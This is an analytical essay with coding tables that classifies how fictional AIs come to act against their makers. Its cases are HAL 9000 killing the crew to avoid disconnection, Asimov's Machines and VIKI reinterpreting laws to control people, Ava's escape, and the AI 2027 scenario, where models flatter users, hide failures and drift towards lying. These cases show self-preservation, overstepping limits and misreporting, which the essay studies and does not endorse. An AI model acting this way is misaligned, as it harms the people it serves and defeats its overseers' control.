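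The SF Encyclopedia entry on *Ex Machina* interprets the blackouts more gently, as a way for Ava to act in private, and considers secrecy an essential part of human self-consciousness. On that view, Ava caused the early blackouts because she wanted privacy, and she may not yet have been planning to escape. Other scenes make it more likely that she already wanted to leave. In the third session she tells Caleb that she would like to visit a busy traffic intersection to watch people, and at the end of the film she goes to one. Escape may even be a means to this goal rather than a goal in itself.

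Ava's aim becomes clear when the doors open and Nathan tells her to return to her room. She asks whether he will ever let her out if she does. He says yes, and she attacks him anyway. She would probably have done much the same at the time of the first session if the doors had been open and Nathan had stood in her way.

It is less clear whether Ava planned from the start to leave Caleb behind. In the third session, she suggests that they visit the intersection together. She may have been using him from the beginning, or she may have meant it and lost interest later, perhaps after he told her that he was there to test her. Nathan's statements don't settle the question, because he first assures Caleb that Ava isn't pretending to like him and later suggests that she is. The ambiguity is deliberate. Garland told Bloomenthal, in *Writing for Robots*, that he had to suggest that Ava's naivety "may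 or may not be an affectation". The coder should treat the escape and the betrayal as separate questions.

| Question | Ash | Colossus | Ava |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What were the goals at the outset? | To bring back the organism for the company | To prevent war | To get out, probably in order to see the world. Her intentions towards Caleb cannot be determined |
| 2. What are they at the end? | The same, perhaps with admiration for the alien added | Probably the same | The same, without Caleb |
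| 3. What caused the difference? | There is none in the main goal | Probably none, but the exchange with Guardian could hide one | None for the escape. For leaving Caleb, cannot be determined |
| 4. By whose standard is the result judged? | The company's intentions: aligned. The crew's interests: misaligned throughout | The letter of its task: arguably aligned. Its makers' intentions: misaligned | Nathan's intentions: the attempt is aligned, the killing is not. Caleb's interests: misaligned |
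| 5. How does the narration judge it? | With horror, at the company as well as at Ash | With horror in the film. The novel's last word, "Never?", leaves some doubt | Left open |
| 6. Which passages support each answer? | The quarantine breach; Ripley's discovery of the order | The activation; the missile exchange; the final broadcast | The early power cuts; the third session; the fight with Nathan; the locked door |

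### Three sources of initial misalignment

Ash, Colossus and Ava are all plausible cases of initial misalignment, but the misalignment has a different source in each. Ash has a hidden principal. He acts for the company without the crew's knowledge and does exactly what it asked. Colossus has a badly specified goal. Its makers gave it the task openly but failed to rule out ways of carrying it out that they would have hated. Ava has a concealed goal of her own, which is to escape.

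These sources are easier to tell apart by what would have removed the conflict than by concealment alone. Ash and Ava both hide what they want, and even Colossus keeps quiet for a while about the attempts to disarm its missiles. For Ash, a new order from the company would presumably have been enough, unless his admiration for the alien had become a goal in its own right. Colossus needed a better definition of its task, which its makers could have supplied only before they gave up control. Letting Ava leave might have satisfied her, though no new instruction would have.

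Ava's case also shows that a goal can be an AI's own even if someone else gave it to the AI. Nathan tells Caleb that Ava was "a rat in a maze" with one way out, and that the real test was whether she could use Caleb to escape. He may have programmed her to want freedom, or locked her up and relied on her to want it. In his video files, an earlier android repeatedly asks why he won't let her out, which fits both possibilities. Either way, Ava pursues freedom for herself, whereas Ash pursues the organism for the company. The coder can record who a goal serves even when its origin is unclear.

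Where a character's goal comes from affects what a reader could learn from the story. *Alien* is largely about an employer that considers its crew expendable, and the story might have changed little if Ash had been an obedient human. Counting him and Ava together as "deceptive AI" would lose this difference. It would also leave out Colossus, which mostly tells the truth but does far more damage than either of them.

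### Where the test fails

The same-situation test needs enough early material to judge what the character would have done. Ava's early conversations with Caleb don't show whether she meant to abandon him, so "cannot be determined" has to be an allowed label. Without it, coders will guess, and if two of them make the same guess, their agreement will look like evidence from the text.

This label applies when it is unclear whether there was a change at all, while "not shown" applies when only the cause of a change is unclear. To stop coders from using this label for every difficult case, the codebook could require them to describe two incompatible readings and confirm that no passage rules out either one. Ava's feelings for Caleb meet that requirement, but Ash's main goal does not, because the discovery of the order rules out the innocent reading.

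The test also can't distinguish a goal that the AI always held from a disposition that only the later situation could trigger, and more early scenes would not necessarily fix this. A hospital scheduler might never have considered its own shutdown, but would lock the administrators out if they ever proposed one. It passes the test just as easily as a scheduler that has been plotting since its first week, because both would behave the same way on the last night. Yet the first scheduler was not pursuing anything at odds with the hospital until somebody threatened it, and it is doubtful whether "initial misalignment" is the right term for it.

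It is unclear whether even Ash had his goal from the start. In dialogue quoted on Movie Mistakes' *Alien* page, Ripley's captain says that the company replaced his previous science officer with Ash two days before departure. This suggests that the company put Ash aboard to capture an alien, but doesn't establish when he received the order. Ash describes the crew's other priorities as "rescinded", which could mean that he had ordinary duties until the order arrived. He may have boarded intending to capture an alien, or only ready to do whatever the company asked. The test's result is the same in both cases. HAL 9000, a disputed case of initial misalignment, presents a similar difficulty.

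Evidence of preparation can sometimes show whether an AI was pursuing its later aim from the start. An AI that copies passwords months before anyone threatens it already has a use for them in mind. Ava's power cuts before Caleb's arrival may be similar evidence, although a wish for privacy would also explain them. If there is no preparation, the coder can still record that the AI's goals show no change, but should leave open whether the later aim was there from the start.

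## Conflicting orders and HAL 9000

HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship *Discovery* in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills four of the five people aboard. It is hard to say whether he was disposed to do this from the start, partly because different versions of the story explain him differently. Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film gives almost no explanation, while Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year gives a detailed one. Clarke's 1982 sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*, and Peter Hyams's 1984 film of it, *2010: The Year We Make Contact*, present a version of Clarke's explanation as the official diagnosis.

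### What HAL does in the film

Early in the film, HAL tells a television interviewer that his series is "by any practical definition of the words, foolproof and incapable of error". He controls nearly every system on the ship, plays chess with the astronaut Frank Poole and looks after three scientists in hibernation. Unlike Poole and his colleague Dave Bowman, HAL knows that the ship is going to Jupiter because an alien object on the Moon sent a radio signal there.

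HAL first behaves oddly in a conversation with Bowman. He says he can't rid himself of the suspicion that there are "some extremely odd things about this mission", and mentions rumours of something dug up on the Moon. Bowman guesses that HAL is preparing a psychological report on the crew, and after a pause HAL agrees. Immediately afterwards, he announces that the AE-35 unit, part of the antenna that links the ship to Earth, is about to fail.

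Bowman fetches the unit and finds nothing wrong with it. HAL suggests putting it back and waiting for it to fail. Mission Control then reports that, according to its own 9000 computer, HAL's twin, HAL has made a mistake. HAL blames human error and says the 9000 series has a perfect record. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod where they think he can't hear them. They agree to disconnect him if he proves to be malfunctioning, but HAL reads their lips.

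While Poole is outside refitting the unit, HAL takes control of his pod and kills him with it. Bowman goes out to rescue Poole, and HAL switches off the scientists' life support. When Bowman asks to come back in, HAL refuses, saying in a transcript on a University of Illinois page that the mission is too important for Bowman to jeopardise and that HAL can't allow the astronauts to disconnect him. Bowman gets in through the emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory modules one by one. HAL admits to "some very poor decisions", insists that he is still enthusiastic about the mission, and says he is afraid. Once HAL is silent, a recorded briefing tells Bowman why the ship was sent.

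The briefing reveals the secret, but nobody in the film connects it with the killings. The film also leaves open whether HAL's fault report was a mistake or a lie, which matters because he makes it before anyone has threatened him. If he knew the unit worked, he was already acting against the crew, perhaps to cut them off from Earth, and the report is evidence of preparation. If he was mistaken, he turned on the astronauts only when they planned to disconnect him.

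### The explanations on offer

In the novel, Clarke describes HAL's thoughts directly. HAL exists to process information accurately, but his orders require him to hide the voyage's purpose from Bowman and Poole. Clarke writes that a conflict "between truth, and concealment of truth" is slowly destroying HAL's integrity. HAL has begun to make mistakes but, like a neurotic blind to his own symptoms, would deny it. According to the LitCharts study guide to *2001*, he might have endured even this if nobody had threatened to disconnect him. He has no idea what unconsciousness would be like, so he decides to protect himself and continue the mission alone, as his emergency orders allow. The conflict thus causes the errors that lead to the threat of disconnection, and HAL kills in response to that threat.

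Kubrick offered another explanation in an interview with Gelmis, in *The Film Director as Superstar*. He blamed the killings on an "acute emotional crisis", comparable to a nervous breakdown, which HAL suffered because he couldn't face the signs that he could make mistakes. This fits HAL's insistence that the error must be human, and it doesn't involve the secret. But it doesn't explain the false fault report, because HAL has to make a mistake before he can refuse to accept it.

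In *2010*, HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, travels to the abandoned *Discovery* and restarts him. Chandra concludes that the order to keep the alien object secret contradicted HAL's basic design and made him paranoid. Killing the crew let HAL obey both instructions, since nobody would be left to deceive. In the 1984 film, Chandra blames the officials responsible: "HAL was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie."

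Chandra's diagnosis in the sequel, that HAL killed to escape the contradiction, differs slightly from the explanation in Clarke's first novel. There, HAL kills mainly because he fears disconnection, although Clarke also writes that he wants to "remove the source of his frustrations". If fear was the motive, a promise to leave HAL switched on might have saved the crew, but removing the contradiction would have required somebody to tell Bowman and Poole the truth.

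HAL's later behaviour supports Chandra's explanation. To escape a disaster at Jupiter, the visiting crew need HAL's help with a manoeuvre that will leave him behind to be destroyed. In the 1984 film, they lie to him about this at first, which risks repeating the original mistake. When Chandra finally tells him the truth, HAL agrees to help, even though he now faces a worse threat than disconnection. The difference may be that he no longer has to deceive anyone, but it may also be due to repairs Chandra has made in the meantime.

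"Conflict between instructions" is therefore a useful way to code the cause of a change. A coder should use it only if the AI is under two instructions that it can't both satisfy, and if the work connects the harmful behaviour to them. The film doesn't meet the second condition. The coder should also write out both instructions, because the same label can refer to different conflicts. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which labels the decisions of fictional AIs and robots, gives "conflicting goals" as one motive for a second false report about the antenna unit, but the conflict it describes is between accuracy and avoiding deactivation, and it never mentions the secret.

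The same entry calls the report deceptive because HAL supposedly knows the unit works. The film contains no second report, so the entry probably draws on the novel or mixes the two versions. Clarke's comment that HAL would have denied his mistakes suggests HAL believed at least the early reports.

### Do HAL's goals change?

If the secret caused the breakdown, HAL has the same instructions on the day of the killings as at launch. He is still supposed to complete the mission, report truthfully and keep the mission's purpose hidden, but his ability to do all three at once seems to change. His behaviour would then have changed while his goals stayed the same, unless he originally had a rule against killing and lost it.

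No finished version shows such a rule, but an early draft had something close to it. In that draft, the computer was a robot named Socrates, and its designer asked it, as a demonstration, to turn off the oxygen to two hibernating people. Socrates refused, citing Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human being. If the film had kept a scene like this for HAL, a coder could compare it with the deaths of the three scientists and record a lost constraint. Without one, a coder has almost nothing to compare in the same-situation test. HAL may have been willing to kill for the mission all along or become willing under strain.

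A malfunction could explain HAL's false report, but it poorly explains what follows, because HAL reads lips, waits until each astronaut is outside and gives coherent reasons. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett asks how a court might excuse HAL, includes a blown fuse and a chip disordered by cosmic rays among the possible causes. The twin's disagreement gives some support to a malfunction, since a computer of the same design reached a different answer, but it fits a breakdown from stress equally well. Dennett also doubts that one mistake proves anything is broken. HAL is a heuristic computer, meaning that he saves time by taking shortcuts that can go wrong, so Dennett considers the claim that HAL is incapable of error the weakest point in Clarke's story.

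Others think HAL was badly specified. A critic at Reactor says he has no real morality, only a "reward function" for completing the mission at all costs. Mind Matters (2026) reads Kubrick's HAL similarly, as a cold device protecting secret orders, but sees something more like a troubled conscience in Clarke's. HAL's words to Bowman from inside the ship support the first reading, as do the emergency orders in the novel, which show that HAL's superiors had considered a mission without a crew.

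But HAL is a doubtful case of initial misalignment. As Bowman disconnects him, HAL recalls becoming operational in January 1992. The order to hide the alien object can't be older than its discovery, which the briefing places only eighteen months back, so HAL must have worked for years without this conflict. A coder can call the conflict initial by counting from launch, but the definition requires counting from activation. The coder would then have to show that HAL was already prepared to sacrifice people when he was activated, which no version of the story settles.

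The novel gives the best evidence for gradual deterioration. LitCharts describes HAL's easygoing personality changing as his guilt over the deception grows. Dennett raises a similar possibility, a "gradual drift into emotional misalignment provoked by the stresses of the mission", which he thinks would justify a verdict of diminished responsibility. This would count as goal drift only if HAL's goals changed along with his emotions. The film gives weaker evidence. HAL misdescribes a move in the chess game, which could be an early symptom or a mistake by the film-makers, and he reports the fault just after asking awkward questions about the mission.

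In the novel, HAL's instructions cause his deterioration, so a coder can combine the last two readings. The simplest label is unchanged orders that HAL became unable to carry out together. His wish to stay conscious is harder to classify, because it may be a goal he always had but never needed to act on, or only a step towards finishing the mission.

| Question | The 1968 film | The 1968 novel | The series up to *2010* |
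|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What were the goals at the outset? | To complete the mission; little else is clear | To complete the mission and report truthfully, with the order to conceal added later | The same as in the novel |
| 2. What are they at the end? | To complete the mission and stay connected; whether this is a change cannot be determined | Probably the same, with the mission now continuing without the crew | To help the crew, without having to deceive them |
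| 3. What caused the difference? | Not shown | Conflict between instructions, then the threat of disconnection | The conflict caused the breakdown; repair and honesty ended it |
| 4. By whose standard is the result judged? | The crew's interests: misaligned by the time of the killings | The crew's interests: misaligned. His superiors' intentions: arguable, given the emergency orders | The visiting crew's interests: aligned after the restart |
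| 5. How does the narration judge it? | With horror, then some pity | With sympathy for HAL's distress | It clears HAL of blame |
| 6. Which passages support each answer? | The fault report; the refusal to let Bowman in; the disconnection | Clarke's account of HAL's thoughts | Chandra's diagnosis; HAL's last decision |
| Short label | Unexplained turn | Instruction conflict | Conflict followed by restoration |

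Chandra may be right that the officials, not HAL, were to blame for the killings, but a coder judging by the crew's interests should still record misalignment in any version. "Restoration" seems a better word than "growth" for the series because HAL goes back to being a reliable colleague. Someone who thinks his sacrifice goes beyond anything he would have done before could argue for growth.

### A rule for sequels

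Coders label each work from its own text and record anything a sequel adds in a separate label for the series. The film therefore keeps the label "unexplained turn", even though Chandra explains HAL's behavior in the film sequel sixteen years later.

One reason for the rule is that a sequel may invent past events rather than reveal them. In the 1982 novel, Heywood Floyd, the official who appears in the briefing, directly gives the order to keep the secret. In the 1984 film, the White House is responsible instead. The destination also varies. *Discovery* heads for Saturn in Clarke's first novel but is waiting at Jupiter in the second. A coder who wanted to correct the original label would first have to choose between these accounts without any help from the 1968 film.

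The rule should also cover companion works, interviews and abandoned drafts. Although Clarke's first novel isn't a sequel, it isn't a reliable guide to the film. Kubrick told Gelmis that Clarke wrote it from the existing material and an impression of some of the footage, and described the two works as separate attempts to express the same basic story. A draft script in Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick* has a second HAL who tells Bowman that the first has "become dangerously unreliable". This line would be good evidence of deterioration if it were in the film.

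A serious objection to the rule is that it seems arbitrary to accept an explanation in the last chapter but reject one in the next volume, since the same-situation test already counts anything a work discloses later about an AI's early days. Clarke wrote both novels, and the second develops an idea that was already in the first. The rule also produces a label that doesn't describe the HAL many people know, who is a mixture of Kubrick's scenes and Chandra's diagnosis. Many summaries in text collections combine the two.

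The summaries are easier to deal with, because the unit there is the document. A web page that describes the film and adds Chandra's diagnosis should get the label "instruction conflict", while one that describes only the film should not. (The keyword filter that Tice and colleagues built would discard both for naming HAL.)

The objection about chapters and volumes is stronger, and it justifies an exception for stories published in instalments, such as a television serial or a novel split into volumes. Coders can treat the instalments as one work if the earlier part plainly stops before its story is finished. Some cases will still be disputed, but HAL's shouldn't be, because the 1968 film was complete without an explanation and Clarke didn't publish Chandra's explanation until fourteen years later.

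## Reinterpreted instructions in Asimov's robot stories and the film I, Robot

HAL broke down under conflicting orders. Isaac Asimov's robots often face similar conflicts, and a few resolve them by deciding that an old instruction covers more than the people who wrote it intended. Nearly the same reasoning appears in a 1950 short story, a 1985 novel and a 2004 film, which differ sharply on whether it is wise.

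Nearly all of Asimov's robots operate under the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out together in "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure "a human being", or to let one come to harm by failing to act. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Roger Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* describes the Laws as mainly a literary device, with enough ambiguity and apparent inconsistency to give Asimov the conflicts for a great many stories. Many of the plots are based on quibbles over definitions, such as the meaning of "human", according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*. In the three works discussed here, robots that start with a law about "a human being" come to protect humanity as a whole.

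### A run of small mistakes

"The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in Asimov's collection *I, Robot*, takes place in 2052. Four supercomputers called the Machines, one for each region, run the world's economy and have more or less abolished war and famine. Then small things start to go wrong. A canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, and a steel company produces too much. In the Eastern Region, waste has risen from about a thousandth of one per cent of production in the early years towards a tenth.

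Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, considers much the same list of causes as a coder would. His chief roboticist rules out a fault in the Machines, but admits that no human could check them, because they were developed over ten rounds in which each artificial brain helped to design the next. A regional official rules out false data, since the Machines reject any figure that doesn't fit the rest of their data. Byerley concludes that people must be disobeying the Machines. Several of the managers involved belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, and he plans to outlaw it.

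Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that the mistakes are deliberate. If an executive tends to disobey, she says, the Machine will allow for that in its next answer, so disobedience can't explain the losses. She thinks the Machines are easing members of the Society out of positions where they could do damage. One member owned an iodine plant, lost it to a more efficient competitor and now works there as an engineer.

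Calvin admits that this is a guess, though one based on a lifetime of work with robots. The Machines never give their reasons. When Byerley's staff asked one about the steel, it answered, "The matter admits of no explanation", which Calvin takes as a refusal to explain. A coder should therefore attribute the motive to Calvin and not to the narrator. Her theory does have some support that Byerley's lacks. Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, insisted that he had followed the Machine's figures faithfully and that its answer had changed when his superiors checked it after a cave-in. His regional chief dismisses this as an excuse. If Villafranca was telling the truth, the Machine misled him and he didn't disobey it.

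Brief descriptions of the story differ so much that a coder who had only one might record a malfunction, a coup or a minor breach of the rules. Deseret News (2026) says the Machines "are starting to glitch", which is how things look before Calvin explains them. TV Tropes' *The Evitable Conflict* lists the story among Asimov's few about robots taking over the world. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says the Machines technically violate the First Law, but cause only very slight harm.

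### From a human being to humanity

Calvin argues that the Machines, as robots, follow the First Law. But because they work for all humanity rather than any single person, the law becomes a ban on harming humanity or, through inaction, letting it come to harm. In her view, economic disruption harms humanity most, and the destruction of the Machines is the most likely cause of such disruption. The Machines must therefore preserve themselves, which means dealing with the people who threaten them.

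This sounds like a deduction from the First Law, but the law protects every human being, whoever a robot happens to work for. Working for everyone gives a robot more people to look after, without giving it permission to hurt any of them. With the missing steps filled in, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm.
2. Humanity consists of human beings, so a robot must also prevent harm to people in general.
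3. Sometimes a robot can prevent harm to people in general only by harming a few of them.
4. In such a case, the harm to people in general counts for more.
5. The robot can tell when it is in such a case.
6. The robot must then harm the few.

In the situation described in step 3, the First Law forbids both courses, one as injury and the other as inaction, and doesn't specify which is worse. Step 4 adds a new premise by ranking them. Step 5 is also new, but it is easier to overlook because it concerns the robot's judgement rather than its duties.

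The iodine plant shows how the ranking can change while the wording of the First Law stays the same. The Machine could have left the owner in place and accepted a slightly higher risk of disorder, or it could have let him lose his factory. Someone who reads the First Law as a ban on hurting people would expect the Machine to leave him alone. Once the Machine puts humanity first, ruining him becomes the better choice.

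The argument also depends on the law's second half, about inaction. In "Little Lost Robot", another story in the collection, engineers leave this clause out of some robots' First Law because robots keep destroying themselves trying to rescue people from harmless doses of radiation. A Machine with this shorter law would have no duty to prevent harm, so the argument would stop at step 2. (Removing the clause is also dangerous, since such a robot could drop a weight over someone, knowing that it could catch it, and then decide not to.) The story is also a useful contrast for coders because the engineers change the law's wording, whereas the Machines reinterpret the existing wording.

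### Giskard's doubt

In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robots Daneel and Giskard discover that Kelden Amadiro, a roboticist from another planet, plans to kill everyone on Earth by making its crust radioactive. Giskard can secretly read and alter minds, but the First Law keeps both robots from attacking Amadiro directly. Daneel comes to suspect that another law outranks the original three, and he calls it the Zeroth Law: a robot must not harm humanity, or stand by while humanity comes to harm.

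The new premise is easier to find here than in Calvin's argument. Fandomania's *The Fourth Robot Novel* points out that Daneel traces the idea to the dying words of Elijah Baley, a human detective who was his friend and former partner. Baley compared a single life to a thread in a tapestry and told Daneel to keep his mind on the whole. This is close to step 4, and it came to Daneel from Baley rather than from the Laws.

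The wording of the Laws changes somewhat in this novel. *Pandora's box* notes that Asimov added an exception to the First Law for cases where following it would violate the Zeroth. The robots reason their way towards this exception with great difficulty, and no engineer installs it. When Daneel starts to wonder aloud whether robots might modify the Laws themselves, Giskard faintly tells him to go no further, and a hum obscures Daneel's voice as he agrees. This comes closer to self-modification than anything Calvin attributes to the Machines. A coder can record the designers' unaltered text separately from the robots' own statement of the law, which has gained a clause.

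When the robots find Amadiro and his assistant Mandamus on Earth, Giskard alters Amadiro's mind to stop him. Mandamus then claims that he only wanted the radioactivity to build up over many decades, which would give people time to leave. Giskard lets him go ahead and erases his memory of it. Giskard believes that humanity has grown stale on Earth and will flourish if it has to settle the galaxy. But he can't be sure, and the strain of breaking the First Law for an uncertain benefit destroys his brain. Before it fails, he passes his telepathic powers on to Daneel.

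Giskard seems to accept step 4, but he can't convince himself of step 5. Daneel never quite solves this problem either. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set thousands of years later, he concedes that the robots could never decide in practice what injures humanity, because a person is a concrete object and humanity "is an abstraction". Under the rule for sequels, this admission belongs in a label for the series, not in one for *Robots and Empire*.

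Translations can also complicate the baseline. In the 1956 French version of *The Caves of Steel*, the first novel to feature Daneel, the translator Jacques Brécard has Baley reflect that a robot could harm a person if it found a way to prove that humanity in general would benefit. French readers met something like the Zeroth Law almost thirty years before Asimov spelled it out. This version would have stopped Giskard, because it required proof and he had none.

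### VIKI's certainty

The film *I, Robot* (2004) shares a title and a few names with Asimov's book, but it began as an unrelated murder mystery called *Hardwired*. The writers added the Three Laws and Susan Calvin only after the studio decided to use Asimov's title. A coder shouldn't treat the film as a sequel or use Calvin's explanation from 1950 to account for what it leaves unexplained.

VIKI is the central computer of a robot manufacturer in Chicago. She has concluded that humans will cause their own extinction if left unchecked, so she sends the company's newest robots into the streets to impose a curfew and overpower anyone who resists. When the detective Del Spooner confronts her, she says the Three Laws require this and that her understanding of them has evolved. Her reasoning has the same gap at step 4 as Calvin's.

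Robots in the film rank people against each other even without VIKI. Before the story begins, a robot pulled Spooner out of a sinking car and left a twelve-year-old girl to drown because his odds of survival were better. That robot was choosing whom to rescue and injured nobody, whereas VIKI uses a ranking to justify attacking people.

VIKI is a case of reinterpretation, but the robots that carry out her plan are a case of value corruption, because she changed their constraints from outside. She reprogrammed them so that they can ignore the Laws when a human is hostile, and they return to normal as soon as Spooner destroys her.

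### Why the framing differs

"The Evitable Conflict" ends with Byerley and Calvin disagreeing about the Machines' control of the future. He finds it horrible, and she replies, "Perhaps how wonderful!" The narration leans towards Calvin, who gets the last word in the argument and then describes robots as standing between mankind and destruction. This fits Googe's (2017) account of Asimov, who still believed after the Second World War that technology could help humanity and even prevent conflict. *Robots and Empire* treats Giskard as a tragic hero, while the film makes VIKI the villain and her destruction the happy ending.

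The amount of harm they do could explain the contrast between VIKI and the Machines, but not between VIKI and Giskard. A handful of people lose their positions because of the Machines, and Shmoop describes the members of the Society as only slightly hurt, although the cave-in at the canal could easily have killed someone. VIKI's robots attack a police station and put whole cities under guard. Giskard, however, lets a planet slowly become uninhabitable. David Langford, who reviewed the novel for the magazine *White Dwarf*, thought the Zeroth Law amounted to the end justifying the means, and was puzzled that Asimov didn't seem even mildly worried.

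Nobody in any of these works agrees to the new reading, so lack of consent doesn't explain the difference either. The world's governments gave the Machines control of the economy, but not permission to remove the Machines' critics. Calvin answers that humanity never had much say in its future anyway. Giskard erases the memory of the one man he has an understanding with. Once her plan is under way, VIKI is more open than Giskard or the Machines, since people under a curfew at least know about it. This openness probably counts against her with the audience, because it gives people in the film something to resist and viewers somebody to side with.

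Doubt matters more. VIKI insists that her logic is undeniable, while Sonny, a robot whose designer left him free to disregard the Laws, replies that he can see the logic but finds it heartless. Giskard's doubt kills him, which makes his decision look more like a sacrifice than a seizure of power. But doubt can't explain why the Machines are portrayed so favorably, because nobody knows whether they have any.

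The rest is probably due to point of view and outcome. Readers hear about the Machines from Calvin, who trusts robots more than she trusts most people, and they follow Daneel and Giskard's reasoning for a whole novel. VIKI explains herself near the end, after her robots have repeatedly attacked the hero. Asimov's earlier books had already described both a radioactive Earth and a galactic empire, so readers who knew them could see that Giskard's gamble would succeed. Spooner destroys VIKI before anyone can find out whether she was right about extinction. These differences don't make the inference any better in the 1985 novel than in the 2004 film, so a coder who relied on the narration would give opposite labels to very similar reasoning.

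### Three possible codes

One coder might record no change of goal. The robots still protect people, and only their view of what protection requires has changed. This code is plausible if an AI keeps to the old reading wherever it can and does no more harm than the new one requires. The Machines fit fairly well. The owner of the iodine plant still has a decent job, and Calvin predicts that Byerley will keep running into trouble if he tries to outlaw the Society. If the Machines had come to value their survival for its own sake, they ought to have welcomed a purge of their enemies.

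Another coder might record a change of goal, because the robots used to protect individuals and now protect something else at their expense. The best evidence for this would be two scenes in which an AI faces the same choice and decides differently. *Robots and Empire* comes close. At first neither Giskard nor Daneel can act directly against Amadiro, but by the end Giskard alters Amadiro's mind. Giskard as first depicted would not have done so in the same situation, and his conversations with Daneel show why he changed. Yet the First Law still has enough force to kill him, so it is more accurate to say that he added a second goal above the original one than that he replaced it. A reader who shares the novel's outlook could call this growth, although that label fits Andrew Martin, another Asimov robot, much better.

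The remaining possibility is initial misalignment, but the film supports the view that the Laws were faulty from the start and VIKI became misaligned only later. The Laws allowed her reading all along, and her designer, Alfred Lanning, says in a recorded message that they can lead to only one logical outcome, revolution. An AI is misaligned at the outset, however, only if it already reads its instructions in the harmful way. VIKI says that her understanding evolved, which suggests that she worked under the ordinary reading for a while. Colossus, by contrast, pursued its badly specified goal as soon as its makers switched it on.

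Readers cannot tell when the Machines began to interpret the First Law as they do. The errors are recent, but the Machines may have held the same view for years before they had any serious opponents to remove. Asimov didn't write an early scene that would settle the question by making a Machine weigh one person's interests against everyone else's.

| Question | The Machines | Giskard | VIKI |
|---|---|---|---|
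| 1. What were the goals at the outset? | To protect people; how they ranked humanity against individuals cannot be determined | To protect individual people | Probably to protect individual people |
| 2. What are they at the end? | To protect humanity, at a small cost to some people | To protect humanity, with the First Law still in force below that | To protect humanity by controlling people |
| 3. What caused the difference? | Reinterpretation, according to Calvin, if there was a change | Reinterpretation, prompted by Baley's words and by Daneel | Reinterpretation, as her understanding evolved |
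| 4. By whose standard is the result judged? | Humanity's interests: aligned, if Calvin is right. The Society's interests: misaligned | Humanity's interests: aligned, if his prediction holds. The interests of people on Earth: misaligned | Lanning's intentions: misaligned. The interests of people under the curfew: misaligned |
| 5. How does the narration judge it? | With approval, over Byerley's objection | With sympathy | With horror |
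| 6. Which passages support each answer? | Villafranca's complaint; the refusal to explain; Calvin's argument | The talks with Daneel; the scene with Amadiro and Mandamus; Giskard's death | Lanning's message; the curfew; VIKI's speech to Spooner |

None of these works shows the designers calmly telling the AI that they meant individual people, though that scene would help the coder most. If the AI accepted the correction, the coder could conclude that it had cared about the instruction all along and misread it. If it refused, protecting humanity would look like a goal of its own. But a robot under the Three Laws might well have to refuse, because the Second Law ranks orders below the First, which the robot would by then read as a law about humanity.

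## Self-improvement in Golem XIV and AI 2027

*Golem XIV* and *AI 2027* both follow an AI's goals as it becomes more intelligent. In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, a military computer becomes far more intelligent than its makers and takes up philosophy. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a company's models acquire goals that nobody intended, until one of them builds a successor to serve itself. Earlier artificial brains also helped to design the Machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", but the story doesn't describe what happened to their goals from one generation to the next.

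### A war computer that loses interest in war

Lem's book is a set of invented documents. Irving T. Creve's foreword, dated 2027, tells the history of military computing up to Golem. An unsigned forewarning gives a hostile view from the Pentagon, and a memo advises people who are about to talk to Golem for the first time. The book then presents two of Golem's lectures, one on human beings and one on itself, and ends with an afterword by Richard Popp, dated 2047.

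The Pentagon builds Golem to help it fight wars. As Golem's intelligence rises, it finds the military's requirements logically inconsistent and stops caring about them. It becomes conscious, starts raising its own intelligence, and then pauses so that it can still talk to people before it leaves them behind. During the pause, it lectures on humanity's place in evolution. Eventually it stops communicating, and nobody knows why.

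Golem is a failure by its sponsors' standard, since they paid for a strategist and it gives lectures instead. But it harms nobody, and people outside the Pentagon might well prefer a military computer that won't plan wars. A coder who judges only by the makers' intentions would label both Golem and Colossus "misaligned", although Colossus kills people and Golem only declines to do its job. A coder therefore needs to record whether an AI disagrees with its makers, what it does about the disagreement, and who suffers from it.

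A single label would also obscure whether Golem's goals changed at all. The Pentagon assigned it to military work, but that doesn't show it ever cared about winning wars. Perhaps it did care, and lost the goal as it grew more intelligent. Or perhaps it always wanted to understand things, and worked on strategy until it noticed that the subject made no sense. In that case, only its beliefs changed. Lem favoured something like the second reading when he said that curiosity was the one trait Golem shared with humans. But he said so outside the book, and under the rule for interviews and companion works, his remark can't settle the book's label. Golem's initial goals should therefore stay "cannot be determined".

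Self-modification is a doubtful cause too, because Golem apparently loses interest in war before it starts to improve itself. Its makers' improvements might explain the change. Lem published the material up to the first lecture in 1973 and the complete book in 1981, so a coder who has only the earlier text will find the turn to philosophy but not the final silence.

### How the goals change in AI 2027

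OpenBrain, the company in *AI 2027*, gives its models a "Spec", a document of goals, rules and principles. Its researchers can only train a model to behave as the Spec requires, and they have no reliable way to check whether it has adopted the principles or only learned to appear to.

The early models are mild cases. Agent-1 flatters its users, and in a few rigged demonstrations it hides evidence that it has failed at a task. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe Agent-2 as mostly aligned, though it tends to repeat the company's line. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape and survive on its own, but the tests measure only whether it could, not whether it would want to.

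Agent-3 changes more. An appendix to *AI 2027* describes its development in stages. At first, the model can imitate any author and has no settled identity. Alignment training then turns it into a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and the appendix states plainly that this works. But the company goes on to train it to carry out tasks by itself, and this gradually distorts what it learned:

- It starts to read "honest" more loosely, so that a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as dishonest.
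- It reweighs its principles, deciding that an assistant that is supposed to be helpful and harmless as well as honest may lie to complete a task.
- It begins to pursue useful steps, such as gathering resources and impressing people, for their own sake. It used to work out how each step would make it a better assistant, but this reasoning costs effort, and training slowly squeezes it out.

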